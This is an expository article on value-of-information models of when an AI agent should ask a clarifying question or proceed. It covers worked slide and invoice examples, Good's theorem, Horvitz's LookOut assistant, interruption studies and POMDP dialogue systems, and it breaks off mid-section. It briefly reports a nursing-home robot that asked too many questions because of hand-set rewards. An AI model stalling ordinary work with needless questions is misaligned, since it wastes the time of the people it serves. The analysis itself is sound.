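# Ask or proceed: value-of-information models of an AI agent's choice

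## The choice between asking and proceeding, worked in numbers

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, often in many steps and with nobody watching each one. People instruct agents in ordinary language and leave much unsaid, so a request can have more than one plausible meaning. The agent can act on the meaning it considers most likely, or it can stop and ask. A wrong guess wastes work, and some mistakes, such as deleting a file or emailing the wrong person, are hard to undo. But a question interrupts someone who handed the task over to avoid thinking about it.

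Value-of-information models treat this choice as a calculation. They come from the statistics and decision analysis of the 1950s and 1960s, where a typical problem was how much an oil driller should spend on seismic soundings before sinking a well. The soundings are worth their price only if the result might change what the driller does, and only if the change saves more, on average, than the soundings cost. With the user in place of the soundings, the same reasoning yields a rule for agents: ask when the expected loss that an answer would prevent exceeds the cost of the question. ("Expected" means averaged over the possibilities, each weighted by its probability.)

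### One request with two readings

Suppose a user tells an agent to update the slides for Monday's meeting. The user has two meetings that day, one with a client and one with staff, and each has its own slides. Based on past requests, the agent's belief is a probability of 0.85 that the user means the client meeting (reading A) and 0.15 that the user means the staff meeting (reading B). If the agent updates the wrong slides, the user loses 40 minutes fixing the mistake. This loss is the stakes, L. Answering a question takes the user 3 minutes, much of it spent getting back to the interrupted task. This is the cost of asking, c. L and c must be in the same unit to be compared.

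If the agent proceeds, it updates the client slides. This is a mistake with probability 0.15, so the expected loss is 0.15 × 40 = 6 minutes. Asking always takes 3 minutes, and if the user answers truthfully, the agent updates the right slides. The agent should therefore ask, even though its guess would have been right 85 times in 100. Most of the time, the user will think, correctly in hindsight, that the question was unnecessary.

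The general rule falls out of the same comparison. Let p be the probability of the most probable reading. Proceeding costs (1 − p)L on average and asking costs c, so the agent should proceed when

(1 − p)L < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/L.

The agent should proceed only if its belief exceeds the threshold 1 − c/L. Here the threshold is 1 − 3/40 = 0.925, so an agent with a belief of 0.85 should ask. If the stakes drop to 10 minutes, the threshold drops to 0.70 and the same agent with the same belief should proceed. At 400 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.9925. No fixed level of confidence is therefore enough for all stakes. With a belief of 0.85 and a 3-minute question, the agent should ask when the stakes are above 20 minutes and proceed when they are below.

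Statisticians had this rule long before there were software agents to apply it to. Chow's rule, from 1970, concerns a classifier that may decline to label an item at a fixed loss c, where a wrong label has a loss of 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case, in which the classifier should label an item only when its probability for one class exceeds 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 then lead to the same decision, so the classifier does not need an exact probability. If a wrong label has a loss of L instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1 − c/L. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general rule for mistakes of different sizes, which is to decline whenever the expected loss from labeling is at least c. Declining is only partly like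 asking, because an agent that asks must still act on the answer, whereas a classifier that declines is finished with the item.

The agent does have to be on the right side of the threshold, which depends on its calibration, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. An overconfident agent might put reading A at 0.95 when guesses of this kind are right only 85% of the time. Because 0.95 is above the 0.925 threshold, the agent proceeds, expecting to lose 2 minutes per request. It actually loses 6 on average, twice the time asking would have taken.

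### Value of information, net value and the value of a perfect answer

Requests with many readings, or with mistakes of unequal size, need a little notation. Let r stand for a reading, P(r) for the agent's belief in it, and U(a, r) for the utility of act a when r is what the user meant. Utility is a number for how good the outcome is for the user. In the example it is 0 for the right slides and −40 for the wrong ones. The expected utility of an act is

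EU(a) = Σᵣ P(r) · U(a, r)

which comes to −6 for the client slides and −34 for the staff slides. An agent that proceeds picks the act with the highest expected utility. An agent that asks will hear some answer k, revise its belief to P(r | k), and only then pick. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing in that order:

VOI = Σₖ P(k) · maxₐ Σᵣ P(r | k) · U(a, r) − maxₐ Σᵣ P(r) · U(a, r)

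This formula leaves out the cost of asking, c. The net value of asking is VOI − c, and the agent should ask when it is positive. For the slides, VOI is 0 − (−6) = 6 minutes and c is 3 minutes, so the net value is 3 minutes.

An answer that removes all uncertainty has the highest value any answer can have, the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ U(a, r) − maxₐ Σᵣ P(r) · U(a, r)

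*Meeting 11*, a lecture at Linköping University, gives a quick way to calculate the EVPI. Perfect information leaves no loss, so the EVPI equals the expected loss of the best act available without it, which is 6 minutes for the slides. An agent can compute the EVPI from its belief before it has thought of any particular question, and if the result is below c, there is no point in looking for one. With stakes of 10 minutes, the EVPI is 1.5 minutes, so no 3-minute question would be worth asking.

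The order of moves in these formulas comes from *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. In an interview published as *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg, 2008), Raiffa drew the book's decision tree for its standard problem. The decision maker chooses an experiment, chance produces a result, the decision maker chooses a final act, and chance reveals the true state of things. One of the experiments is a "null experiment", which means acting now without gathering information, so the decision maker compares proceeding and asking on the same scale. The method also requires averaging over beliefs the decision maker does not hold yet. Schlaifer called the spread of these future estimates the pre-posterior distribution.

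Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) shows how to calculate the value of learning a single unknown. In its example, a construction company is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and a clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. The most the company should pay is its expected profit with that information minus its expected profit without it. The company can calculate this difference before learning the bid, and an agent can value a question in the same way before asking it.

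### When the answer may be wrong

Users sometimes answer wrongly because they misread the question or reply in a hurry. (They may also approve something that harms them, a harder case that the off-switch game models.) Suppose the user's answer is right 90% of the time, whichever meeting the user meant. The agent hears "staff" if the user meant the staff meeting and answered correctly, with probability 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, or meant the client meeting and answered wrongly, with probability 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085. The total probability of hearing "staff" is 0.22, so the agent's belief in reading B after that answer is 0.135/0.22, or about 0.61. That is high enough for the agent to switch to the staff slides. If the answer is "client", the agent stays with the client slides.

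Either way, the agent does what the user said, and the user is wrong one time in ten, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 40 = 4 minutes. Asking reduces the expected loss from 6 minutes to 4, so its value is 2 minutes. Because asking takes 3 minutes, the agent should proceed without asking.

At 80% accuracy, the user says "staff" correctly with probability 0.12 and by mistake with probability 0.17. Hearing "staff" therefore raises the agent's belief in reading B from 0.15 to 0.41, but making the client slides is still the better choice. Since no answer would change what the agent does, the value of asking is zero.

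| Accuracy of the answer | Belief in B after hearing "staff" | Value of asking (minutes) | Net value at a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 6 | +3 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 4 | +1 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 2 | −1 |
| 85% | 0.50 | 0 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0 | −3 |

The value runs out at 85% because the agent's own guess is right that often. Above that point each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.4 minutes, and the question breaks even at 92.5%. (This matches the earlier threshold only because 3 minutes happens to be half the EVPI.)

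Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* gives a horse-racing example. A bettor can stake $1 on a horse at even odds, and can first listen to a free tip of doubtful reliability. The tip has value only if the horse's chance of winning is above one half after a favourable forecast and below one half after an unfavourable one. If the bettor starts at 0.6 and the forecast would move that to either 0.7 or 0.55, the tip has no value for this bet, because betting is the better choice either way.

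### Why a free answer cannot lower expected utility

At 80% accuracy, asking gained the agent nothing, but apart from its cost it did no harm. More generally, if an answer is free, an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and may ignore the answer can never expect to do worse by hearing it. I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 note, and the result is usually called Good's theorem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds closely related earlier arguments in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and notes that Good acknowledged Raiffa and Schlaifer.

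The proof starts with an agent that asks but then takes the act it would have chosen without asking, whatever the answer. Its expected utility is the same as if it had not asked, because the revised beliefs, weighted by the chance of each answer, average back to the original belief. If the agent instead switches whenever an answer makes another act look better, each switch raises its expected utility as judged by its revised beliefs, and nothing changes for the other answers. So expected utility averaged over the answers cannot fall, and it rises if there is any chance of an answer that makes another act strictly better.

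In the slides example, with 90% accuracy, an agent that stuck to the client slides after hearing "staff" would expect to lose 24.5 minutes. Switching reduces the expected loss to 15.5 minutes. This saving of about 9 minutes only applies in the 22% of cases where the user says "staff", so the average saving is about 2 minutes, as shown in the table.

Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that Good's theorem rests on the fact that an average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with a government that sets taxes. If it can choose a different regime for each state, it can do at least as well as with one regime for the whole country, because it can still choose the same one everywhere. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the theorem as the claim that a Bayesian agent (one that revises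 its beliefs by the rules of probability) trusts a better-informed version of itself.

That trust depends on the proof's assumptions, which Brian Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that asking leaves the situation as it was. Skyrms's counterexample is a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and lights it beforehand to make sure it will light. For a software agent, the common problem is delay, since the last seat on a flight can sell while the agent waits for a reply. A designer can include the delay in c, but has to notice it first. Sometimes the knowledge itself does harm. Schwarz describes a reader who looks up the villain of a crime novel before deciding whether to read it, and so spoils the better option, which was reading it.

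The agent must also use the answer properly, and must be able to count on doing so. Suppose the agent with the slides always obeys the user, who is right only 80% of the time. It then loses 0.2 × 40 = 8 minutes on average, compared with 6 if it never asks, so asking does harm even if it takes no time. For clarifying questions to a user, this is probably the condition to worry about most, because the others hold at least roughly in ordinary office work.

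Ahmed and Salow add a stranger case, in which the observer reasons correctly but still should not look. A clock with no markings has a hand that can point in 60 directions, and a glance fixes its position only to within one step either way. One bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the position is an odd number, and another offers the same terms for even numbers. Before looking, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. Suppose the observer looks when the hand is at 53. The glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of these are even, so the observer buys the bet on even and loses because 53 is odd. The observer loses in the same way wherever the hand points. This happens because the observer cannot tell exactly which evidence the glance has supplied, and philosophers dispute whether evidence can work like that. Ahmed and Salow advise making the act depend on the answer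 to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way to do that.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, collect other, more technical exceptions from the literature. The theorem can fail when other people react to someone becoming informed, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971, and when an agent's beliefs do not form a proper probability distribution. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), show that it does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as "somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9". When an agent plans several questions ahead, the guarantee applies to the best overall plan. Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019), in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, a paper on inspecting ageing structures, prove that extra information can only help such a plan,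 but warn that this may not hold for plans that are only locally optimal.

### Information gain is a different quantity

An agent that asks whichever question reduces uncertainty most ignores the utilities, and may ask a question whose answer is worth nothing. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σᵣ P(r) · log₂ P(r), in bits. It is zero when the agent is certain, and 1 bit for two equally probable readings. The information gain of a question is the expected drop in entropy from its answer. The 80% accurate answer considered earlier, for example, has an information gain of about 0.15 bits but no value.

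A third reading widens the gap. Suppose the client meeting has a rehearsal, also on Monday, that uses the same slides. The agent now assigns a probability of 0.425 to the client meeting, 0.425 to the rehearsal and 0.15 to the staff meeting. It can ask one of two questions, and the user will answer either truthfully.

- "Is this for the rehearsal?" has an information gain of 0.98 bits.
- "Is this for the staff meeting?" has an information gain of 0.61 bits.

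An agent that maximises information gain asks about the rehearsal. It updates the client slides whether the user says yes or no, although a no raises the probability it assigns to the staff meeting to 0.26. The expected loss therefore stays at 6 minutes, and the user has spent 3 minutes answering. Asking about the staff meeting yields less information but eliminates the expected loss of 6 minutes.

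The British statistician Dennis Lindley derived the measure in 1956 from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. He explicitly intended it for designing experiments whose object is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes wide use of "Lindley's measure" in choosing experimental designs, prior distributions and models. José Bernardo showed in 1979 that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, given a suitable set of decisions and a reasonable constraint on the utility function. Information gain is therefore a sound measure for a scientist who wants the most accurate account of some unknown, but a user who wants slides has a different utility function.

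The two quantities are still confused, partly because of their names. In active inference, a theory of behaviour with a following in robotics and neuroscience, agents pursue a sum of expected reward and information gain, and some researchers have called the information term the "value of information". Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, distinguishes it from Howard's concept and warns that the added term can distract an agent from its task. A similar confusion occurs in work on clarifying questions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a common procedure in which an assistant repeatedly asks the most informative question until it runs out of questions or reaches a set level of confidence. They object that this can give high scores to questions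 with no bearing on the task.

Information gain can also understate a question's value. Suppose the less probable reading has a probability of only 0.01, but a wrong guess would lose 4,000 minutes because the agent would overwrite the only copy of something. A question that settles which reading is right has an information gain of only 0.08 bits, but its value is 0.01 × 4,000 = 40 minutes, more than six times that of the best question about the slides.

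## LookOut, an email assistant with a threshold for asking and a threshold for acting

The agent with the slides had a job to do, so it could only ask first or start at once. An assistant that offers help unprompted can also do nothing. In the late 1990s Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, built LookOut, an assistant that chose among these three options by expected utility. It ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the program.

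When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment because of it. If the probability was low, it did nothing, and if it was middling, it asked the user. If the probability was high, LookOut searched the text for a date and time, interpreting words like "tomorrow" relative to the day the message was sent. It then opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct and save. If the text gave no definite time, LookOut opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends that systems in general do less when they are uncertain, but do it correctly. Showing a whole week also avoids the need for a question, because the view is useful whichever day the sender had in mind.

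In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud, and the user could answer "sure" or "go away" without touching the keyboard. If the user was too busy to reply, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long the program waited depended on the probability that the user wanted help. Ignoring a question was therefore very little trouble for the user, which matters for the calculation below.

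### From an email to a probability

The probability came from a linear support vector machine, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature of a text when sorting texts into two classes. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, 500 relevant to scheduling and 500 not. LookOut kept collecting examples during use. If the user opened a scheduling tool within a set time of reading a message, the program saved that message as relevant. It could also retrain itself on a timetable the user chose.

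Horvitz gives no figures for the classifier's accuracy or calibration, and the even split in the training set raises doubts about its calibration. If only one in ten of a user's emails calls for scheduling, a classifier trained on an even mix will overstate the probability that an email does, unless someone corrects for the difference. When it outputs 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, the right odds are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 0.25. Retraining on the user's own mail might fix this over time, but a new user would see the calendar pop up too often.

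### Six utilities and two thresholds

LookOut can do three things, and the user either wants to schedule something or does not. That makes six outcomes, each with a utility between 0 and 1. Horvitz does not give specific values, so the ones here are only illustrative.

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act (open the calendar) | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

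The figures for asking include everything that follows the question. If the user wants help, the calendar opens slightly late, after a minor interruption. If not, the user has answered a question for no benefit, which is worse than LookOut doing nothing but better than a calendar covering the screen.

Let p be the probability that the user wants to schedule. The expected utilities are

EU(act) = 1·p + 0·(1 − p) = p

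EU(ask) = 0.8·p + 0.6·(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p

EU(nothing) = 0.2·p + 1·(1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p

Each option's expected utility is a straight line in p, and the best option at any p is the one with the highest line. The lines for doing nothing and asking cross where 1 − 0.8p = 0.6 + 0.2p, at p = 0.40. The lines for asking and acting cross where 0.6 + 0.2p = p, at p = 0.75. So LookOut should do nothing below 0.40, ask between 0.40 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. For an email with p = 0.6, asking has an expected utility of 0.72, against 0.60 for acting and 0.52 for doing nothing. If LookOut couldn't ask, it would have a single threshold at about 0.56 and would be least reliable just above and below it.

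In general, writing w for "wanted" and n for "not wanted", the two thresholds are

lower = [U(nothing, n) − U(ask, n)] / [U(nothing, n) − U(ask, n) + U(ask, w) − U(nothing, w)]

upper = [U(ask, n) − U(act, n)] / [U(ask, n) − U(act, n) + U(act, w) − U(ask, w)]

The lower threshold balances the nuisance of a pointless question against the benefit of a welcome one. The upper threshold balances the harm a question prevents if the user doesn't want the action against the annoyance it causes if the user does. If a question causes the same loss c whether or not the user wants the action, and an unwanted action causes a loss L, the upper threshold is the familiar 1 − c/L. The lower threshold is c/M, where M is the loss from doing nothing when the user wanted help.

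Once the program has the two thresholds, it only has to compare p with them, but the thresholds change with the situation. Horvitz points out that missing a chance to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. If the utility of doing nothing for a user who wants help drops from 0.2 to 0, the lower threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.33, so the program should ask at a lower p. An unwanted calendar is worse for a user who is concentrating on another task, and less bad on a large screen where it covers nothing important.

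### What an easy undo does

Suppose the designers let the user dismiss an unwanted calendar with one keystroke. This raises the utility of an unwanted action and leaves the other five utilities unchanged.

| Utility of an unwanted action | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| 0.4 | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.50 | above 0.50 |
| 0.6 | below 0.33 | never | above 0.33 |

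If the utility of an unwanted action is 0.4, the upper threshold drops to 0.50 and most of the range for asking disappears. Once that utility passes about 0.47, asking is never the best choice. An unwanted action is then still slightly worse than an unwanted question, but at any probability low enough for asking to beat acting, doing nothing is better than both. At 0.6 an unwanted action is no worse than an unwanted question, and a wanted action is better than a wanted question, so asking has no advantage over acting.

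A designer can therefore reduce the number of questions by improving the undo button, without changing the classifier. The program will make more mistakes, but the user will still be better off. Each correction also gives the program information about what the user wants, which some later methods use. But the user has to notice the mistakes for this to work. A calendar in the middle of the screen is hard to miss, but if an agent files a document in the wrong folder, the user may not find out for a month, and an undo button will be little help by then.

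### What an interruption costs

The utilities of asking also depend on timing, because a question distracts a user who is still reading and loses much of its value if it comes too late. To find a suitable delay, Horvitz had LookOut record how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools by hand. This time increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, and it stayed within about ten seconds in the data shown for one user. LookOut used a default delay based on these studies, but it could also fit a curve to an individual user or wait for a fixed time if the user preferred. The program could include timing in the calculation by using utilities that vary with message length, or it could first decide whether to ask and then delay the question.

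Later experiments measured how much the timing of an interruption matters. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. The researchers then had 16 students edit documents, summarise video clips and search the web. In most trials, a full-screen window interrupted the students with a paragraph of news, and they had to choose a headline for it. The window appeared at a moment the researchers predicted would be good, such as just after the student had finished a correction, at a moment they predicted would be bad, such as halfway through typing a correction, or at random. Some trials had no interruption.

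The students found interruptions at bad moments more annoying and frustrating, and they rated the program 43% more respectful of their work when it picked a good moment. Adamczyk and Bailey give two inconsistent figures for annoyance. In one place they report that it was 56% higher at the worst moment than at the best. In another they report that it was 56% lower at the best moment than at the worst, which would mean that it more than doubled at the worst moment. The timing had no significant effect on how long the main task took or how quickly the students returned to it, but the software logged events only to the nearest second and could have missed small delays.

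*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports the odder result that people answered emails faster when they were interrupted. In the experiment, 48 people played a personnel manager working through a backlog of emails. In two of three rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by telephone or instant message. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, a round took 22.8 minutes on average without interruptions, 20.3 minutes when the supervisor asked about personnel matters, and 20.6 minutes when the questions were about something else, such as hot dogs for the company party. Interrupted participants made no more errors, though they wrote somewhat shorter emails. They also reported more frustration, effort and stress, with stress rising from 6.9 to above 9 on a 20-point scale.

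Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. Each interruption may still cause a delay right after it, which the faster work later hides. Research at Cardiff University, described in Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009), fits this. After an interruption of only five seconds, people took longer than normal on the next step of a simple seven-step computer task.

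This complicates any estimate of c, the cost of asking. The slides example measured c in minutes and assumed that the user needs much of that time to get back to work. The two larger experiments give little support for such a long delay, and they suggest that a good part of the cost is stress and annoyance, which a measure of time doesn't capture. Neither experiment tested questions from an assistant that participants would benefit from answering, and people may well resent those less than a pop-up about the news. The experiments lasted an hour or two, so they don't show how a month of such questions would affect someone's patience.

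Suppose a bad moment lowers the utility of a pointless question from 0.6 to 0.4. LookOut should then ask only between the thresholds of 0.50 and 0.67, instead of 0.40 and 0.75. If the utility falls to 0.25, LookOut should never ask. A question can therefore be a mistake at a bad moment even if it would be worth asking two minutes later.

### Thresholds set by hand, and in words

LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz remarks that a threshold set directly still implies some set of utilities. By the formula for the upper threshold, a setting of 0.75 implies that the harm a question prevents when the action is unwanted is 3 times the bother it causes when the action is wanted, because 0.75/0.25 = 3. A user who moves the threshold to 0.95 to be safe raises that ratio to 19, which is hard to defend when the unwanted action only opens a calendar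 that closes with one keystroke. The two thresholds determine only two such ratios, not all six utilities, but this is enough to identify an unreasonable setting.

AI developers now also set thresholds in words, by instructing their models when to ask. OpenAI's instructions are in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave and was updated on 29 October 2026. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, a model that draws on remembered context should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly. The Spec gives the example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user before paying one with changed bank details. OpenAI acknowledges that the models it has in use do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

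Those conditions cover the agent's belief and the stakes. The example adds the cost of asking, since an agent that checked every invoice would save its user no work. Suppose a question takes €1 of the user's time and paying a fraudster loses €2,000. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 in 2,000. The example's policy of asking about changed details and paying everything else is right if fraud is more common than that among the changed invoices and rarer among the others, which sounds plausible. For a €20 invoice, the break-even chance is 1 in 20, and the same policy may well produce many needless questions.

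Stating an assumption and carrying on is closer to LookOut's easy undo. The user sees the assumption at once and can step in, so a wrong guess does less damage. This suits a draft that the user will read anyway, but it doesn't help with a bank transfer that has already gone through.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes further changes to the Spec. The model should cover all readings of an ambiguous request where it can, much as LookOut showed a whole week when it could not tell the day. It should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, or who might want to take up a new opportunity. According to the Spec, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants also undermines that person's agency, "risking paternalism or worse". The slides example omits this harm, which lowers the utility of acting without asking even when the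 guess is right. If the utility of a wanted action falls from 1 to 0.9 for this reason, the upper threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

Users keep some control over the threshold, as they did with LookOut. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI now lets users override its rule on controlling and communicating side effects. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, which stresses character and virtue. The more a developer relies on character, the more the threshold depends on the model's judgement of how bad a mistake or an interruption would be for the user.

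## Spoken dialogue systems and helper robots that plan several questions ahead

The calculation for LookOut covered a single question, whose answer settled the matter. A telephone system that books flights has to ask several questions and mishears many of the answers. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, reports that speech recognisers in systems AT&T had in commercial use got 92% of replies to yes/no questions right, but only 78% of replies that named a city. Callers often said things the recogniser could not handle, such as a question of their own or a remark to a colleague. The recogniser gave each guess a confidence score, but any cut-off for accepting guesses let some errors through and rejected some correct guesses.

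One speech recognition error can ruin a whole call. In a conversation that Williams reprints, a travel system asks for the caller's full name and misrecognizes the reply as "Athens in Akron". It then asks whether the caller means Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece, and does not accept "neither". When the caller gives in and picks Georgia, the system starts booking a flight from Athens.

Companies handled this with flow charts in which a designer specified when to confirm an answer and when to move on. A designer can foresee perhaps 100 or 1,000 situations, far fewer than callers produce. From about 2000, several research groups therefore tried the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models decisions over several steps when the true state is hidden. A program using a POMDP treats each answer as uncertain evidence of what the caller wants and itself calculates when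 it has enough evidence to move on.

### How a POMDP handles a conversation

A POMDP has five main parts:

- **States** are the possible true situations, which the system cannot see. For a booking system, the state includes the trip the caller wants.
- **Actions** include questions, confirmations and final acts such as printing a ticket.
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance that an action changes one state into another. A caller's goal mostly stays the same during a call.
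- **Observations** are what the system receives after an action, such as the word "Boston" from the recogniser. The model gives the probability of each observation in each state.
- **Rewards** are the utilities of each action in each state. A question has a small negative reward, which is the cost of asking.

After taking action a and receiving observation o, the system revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

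b′(s′) = η · P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum carries the old belief forward through any change of state. The system then multiplies the result for each state by the probability of the observation in that state, and η rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1. The value of a belief is the most reward the system can expect from there on:

V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

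Here r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, and γ is a discount on later rewards. A question fits this equation like any other action. Its immediate reward is negative, and its benefit appears in the values of the beliefs it may lead to. The same formulation underlies assistance games, in which a person and an agent share a goal that only the person knows at the start. It also underlies SAGE-Agent, a recent method for asking about missing tool inputs.

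A test system that Williams describes has rewards of +10 for the right ticket, −10 for the wrong one and −1 for each question. Suppose a caller has named a destination, and the system's belief is 0.80 for Boston and 0.20 for Austin. Printing a ticket to Boston has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The system could first ask "Boston, is that right?" If the recogniser gets 92% of yes/no replies right, a ticket that follows the reply is right 92% of the time. That gives an expected reward of 8.4, or 7.4 after subtracting 1 for the question. This is more than 6, so the system asks.

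The system hears "no". The chance of hearing "no" is 0.08 if the caller wants Boston and 0.92 if the caller wants Austin, so the belief in Boston falls to 0.064/(0.064 + 0.184) = 0.26. Austin is now ahead at 0.74, but the earlier evidence for Boston still counts, and the "no" may have been a mistake. The system asks about Austin and hears "yes".

| What happened | Belief in Boston | Belief in Austin | Expected reward of the better ticket |
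|---|---|---|---|
| Caller named a city | 0.80 | 0.20 | 6.0 |
| "Boston?" – heard "no" | 0.26 | 0.74 | 4.8 |
| "Austin?" – heard "yes" | 0.03 | 0.97 | 9.4 |

Even a perfect answer could now gain only 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than the penalty for asking a question, so the system prints the ticket to Austin.

### A nursing-home robot and a travel agent

Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000), in *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied the method to Flo, a prototype robot for nursing homes. Flo could tell people the time, their medication schedule or what was on television, and could drive to the kitchen or the bedroom. Its microphone was on the robot, some way from the speaker and close to other noise. The model had 13 states and 20 actions, of which 10 carried out requests and 10 asked for clarification or confirmation. A correct action typically earned 100 points,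 a relevant question lost about 1, and a wrong action lost 100, or more if the robot drove off by mistake.

The researchers compared their POMDP planner with an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which also plans several steps ahead but treats the state as known. Over 100 simulated dialogues, the POMDP planner earned 230.7 points per dialogue and the MDP 49.7. This test favoured the POMDP planner because the simulated people behaved exactly as its model assumed. Three real people then tried both versions. For the two who gained most, errors per request fell from 0.55 to 0.1 and from 0.83 to 0.1. The two versions earned similar rewards with the third person, whose speech the system recognised well, because tracking uncertainty helps little when there are few recognition errors.

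Roy and colleagues complain that their robot was too cautious and asked too many questions. The rewards, which they set by hand, largely explain this. A wrong action leaves the user 200 points worse off than the right one, and each question loses only 1 point, so the threshold 1 − c/L is 0.995 for a question that would settle the matter. They suggest increasing the penalty with each further question, which fits how people tend to react to being asked again.

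In a comparison published in 2007, Williams and Steve Young tested a POMDP planner against an MDP and three hand-written controllers modelled on commercial practice. The MDP kept a single guess about the caller's trip and updated it at every new recognition result. The simulated travel agent sold tickets between three cities, which makes six possible trips. Combining the trip with what the caller had just said and what the two sides had already covered gave 1,944 states. Williams reports that every system did worse as recognition errors increased, but that the POMDP's lead over the MDP grew, and its gain over the hand-written controllers was similar. The evidence again comes from simulation, and three cities are far fewer than the roughly 30,000 places that AT&T's city recogniser had to tell apart.

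### When the first of two questions looks worthless

Planning several questions ahead takes a lot of computation, so a designer may prefer one-step lookahead, which values a question as if the agent had to act right after the answer. This method can badly undervalue questions whose answers are useful only in combination.

Suppose an agent has to arrange a meeting between Ana and Ben, each of whom is in London or Paris today, with all four combinations equally likely. The agent should book a room if they are in the same city and set up a video call if they aren't. The right arrangement has a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0. The agent can ask each of them "Are you in London?", and each question reduces utility by 0.1.

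Without asking, the agent has a 0.5 chance of being right. If Ana says yes, the chance is still 0.5, because Ben could be in either city. The first answer therefore has no value by itself, and asking for it has a net value of −0.1. The same is true of asking Ben first. An agent that looks only one step ahead asks neither question and has an expected utility of 0.5. Asking both makes the agent certain and yields 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

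| Plan | Chance of being right | Cost of asking | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ask one person, then act | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ask both, then act | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

After one answer, the second question is worth 0.5, so an agent using one-step lookahead would ask it, but that agent never asks the first question. A planner that looks two questions ahead avoids this problem. So would an agent that could ask one person "Are you two in the same city?", which yields 0.9, so better questions can sometimes replace deeper planning. The expected value of perfect information is also a warning sign here, because it is 0.5, well above the cost of a question, even though every available question looks worthless.

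The ticket system can fail in a milder way. Suppose it can only repeat "Where to?", with the recogniser right 80% of the time and its errors independent. At a belief of 0.80 in Boston, one more answer would either raise the belief to 0.94 or, by pointing to Austin, lower it to 0.50. The expected reward of printing straight after that answer is 6, the same as printing now, so one-step lookahead stops. If the system instead keeps asking until one city is two answers ahead, it can expect about 6.9 after paying for every question. (A recogniser that keeps mishearing the same accent breaks the assumption of independence, and repeating the question then helps less.)

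### Helpers who may be out of the office

A robot that needs help from people in a building also has to find someone to ask. In *Modeling Humans as Observation Providers using POMDPs* (2011), Stephanie Rosenthal and Manuela Veloso treat people along a robot's route as sources of observations about its location. Each person has a probability of being available and a probability of answering correctly, so a question may get a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. The model also includes a penalty for interrupting each person.

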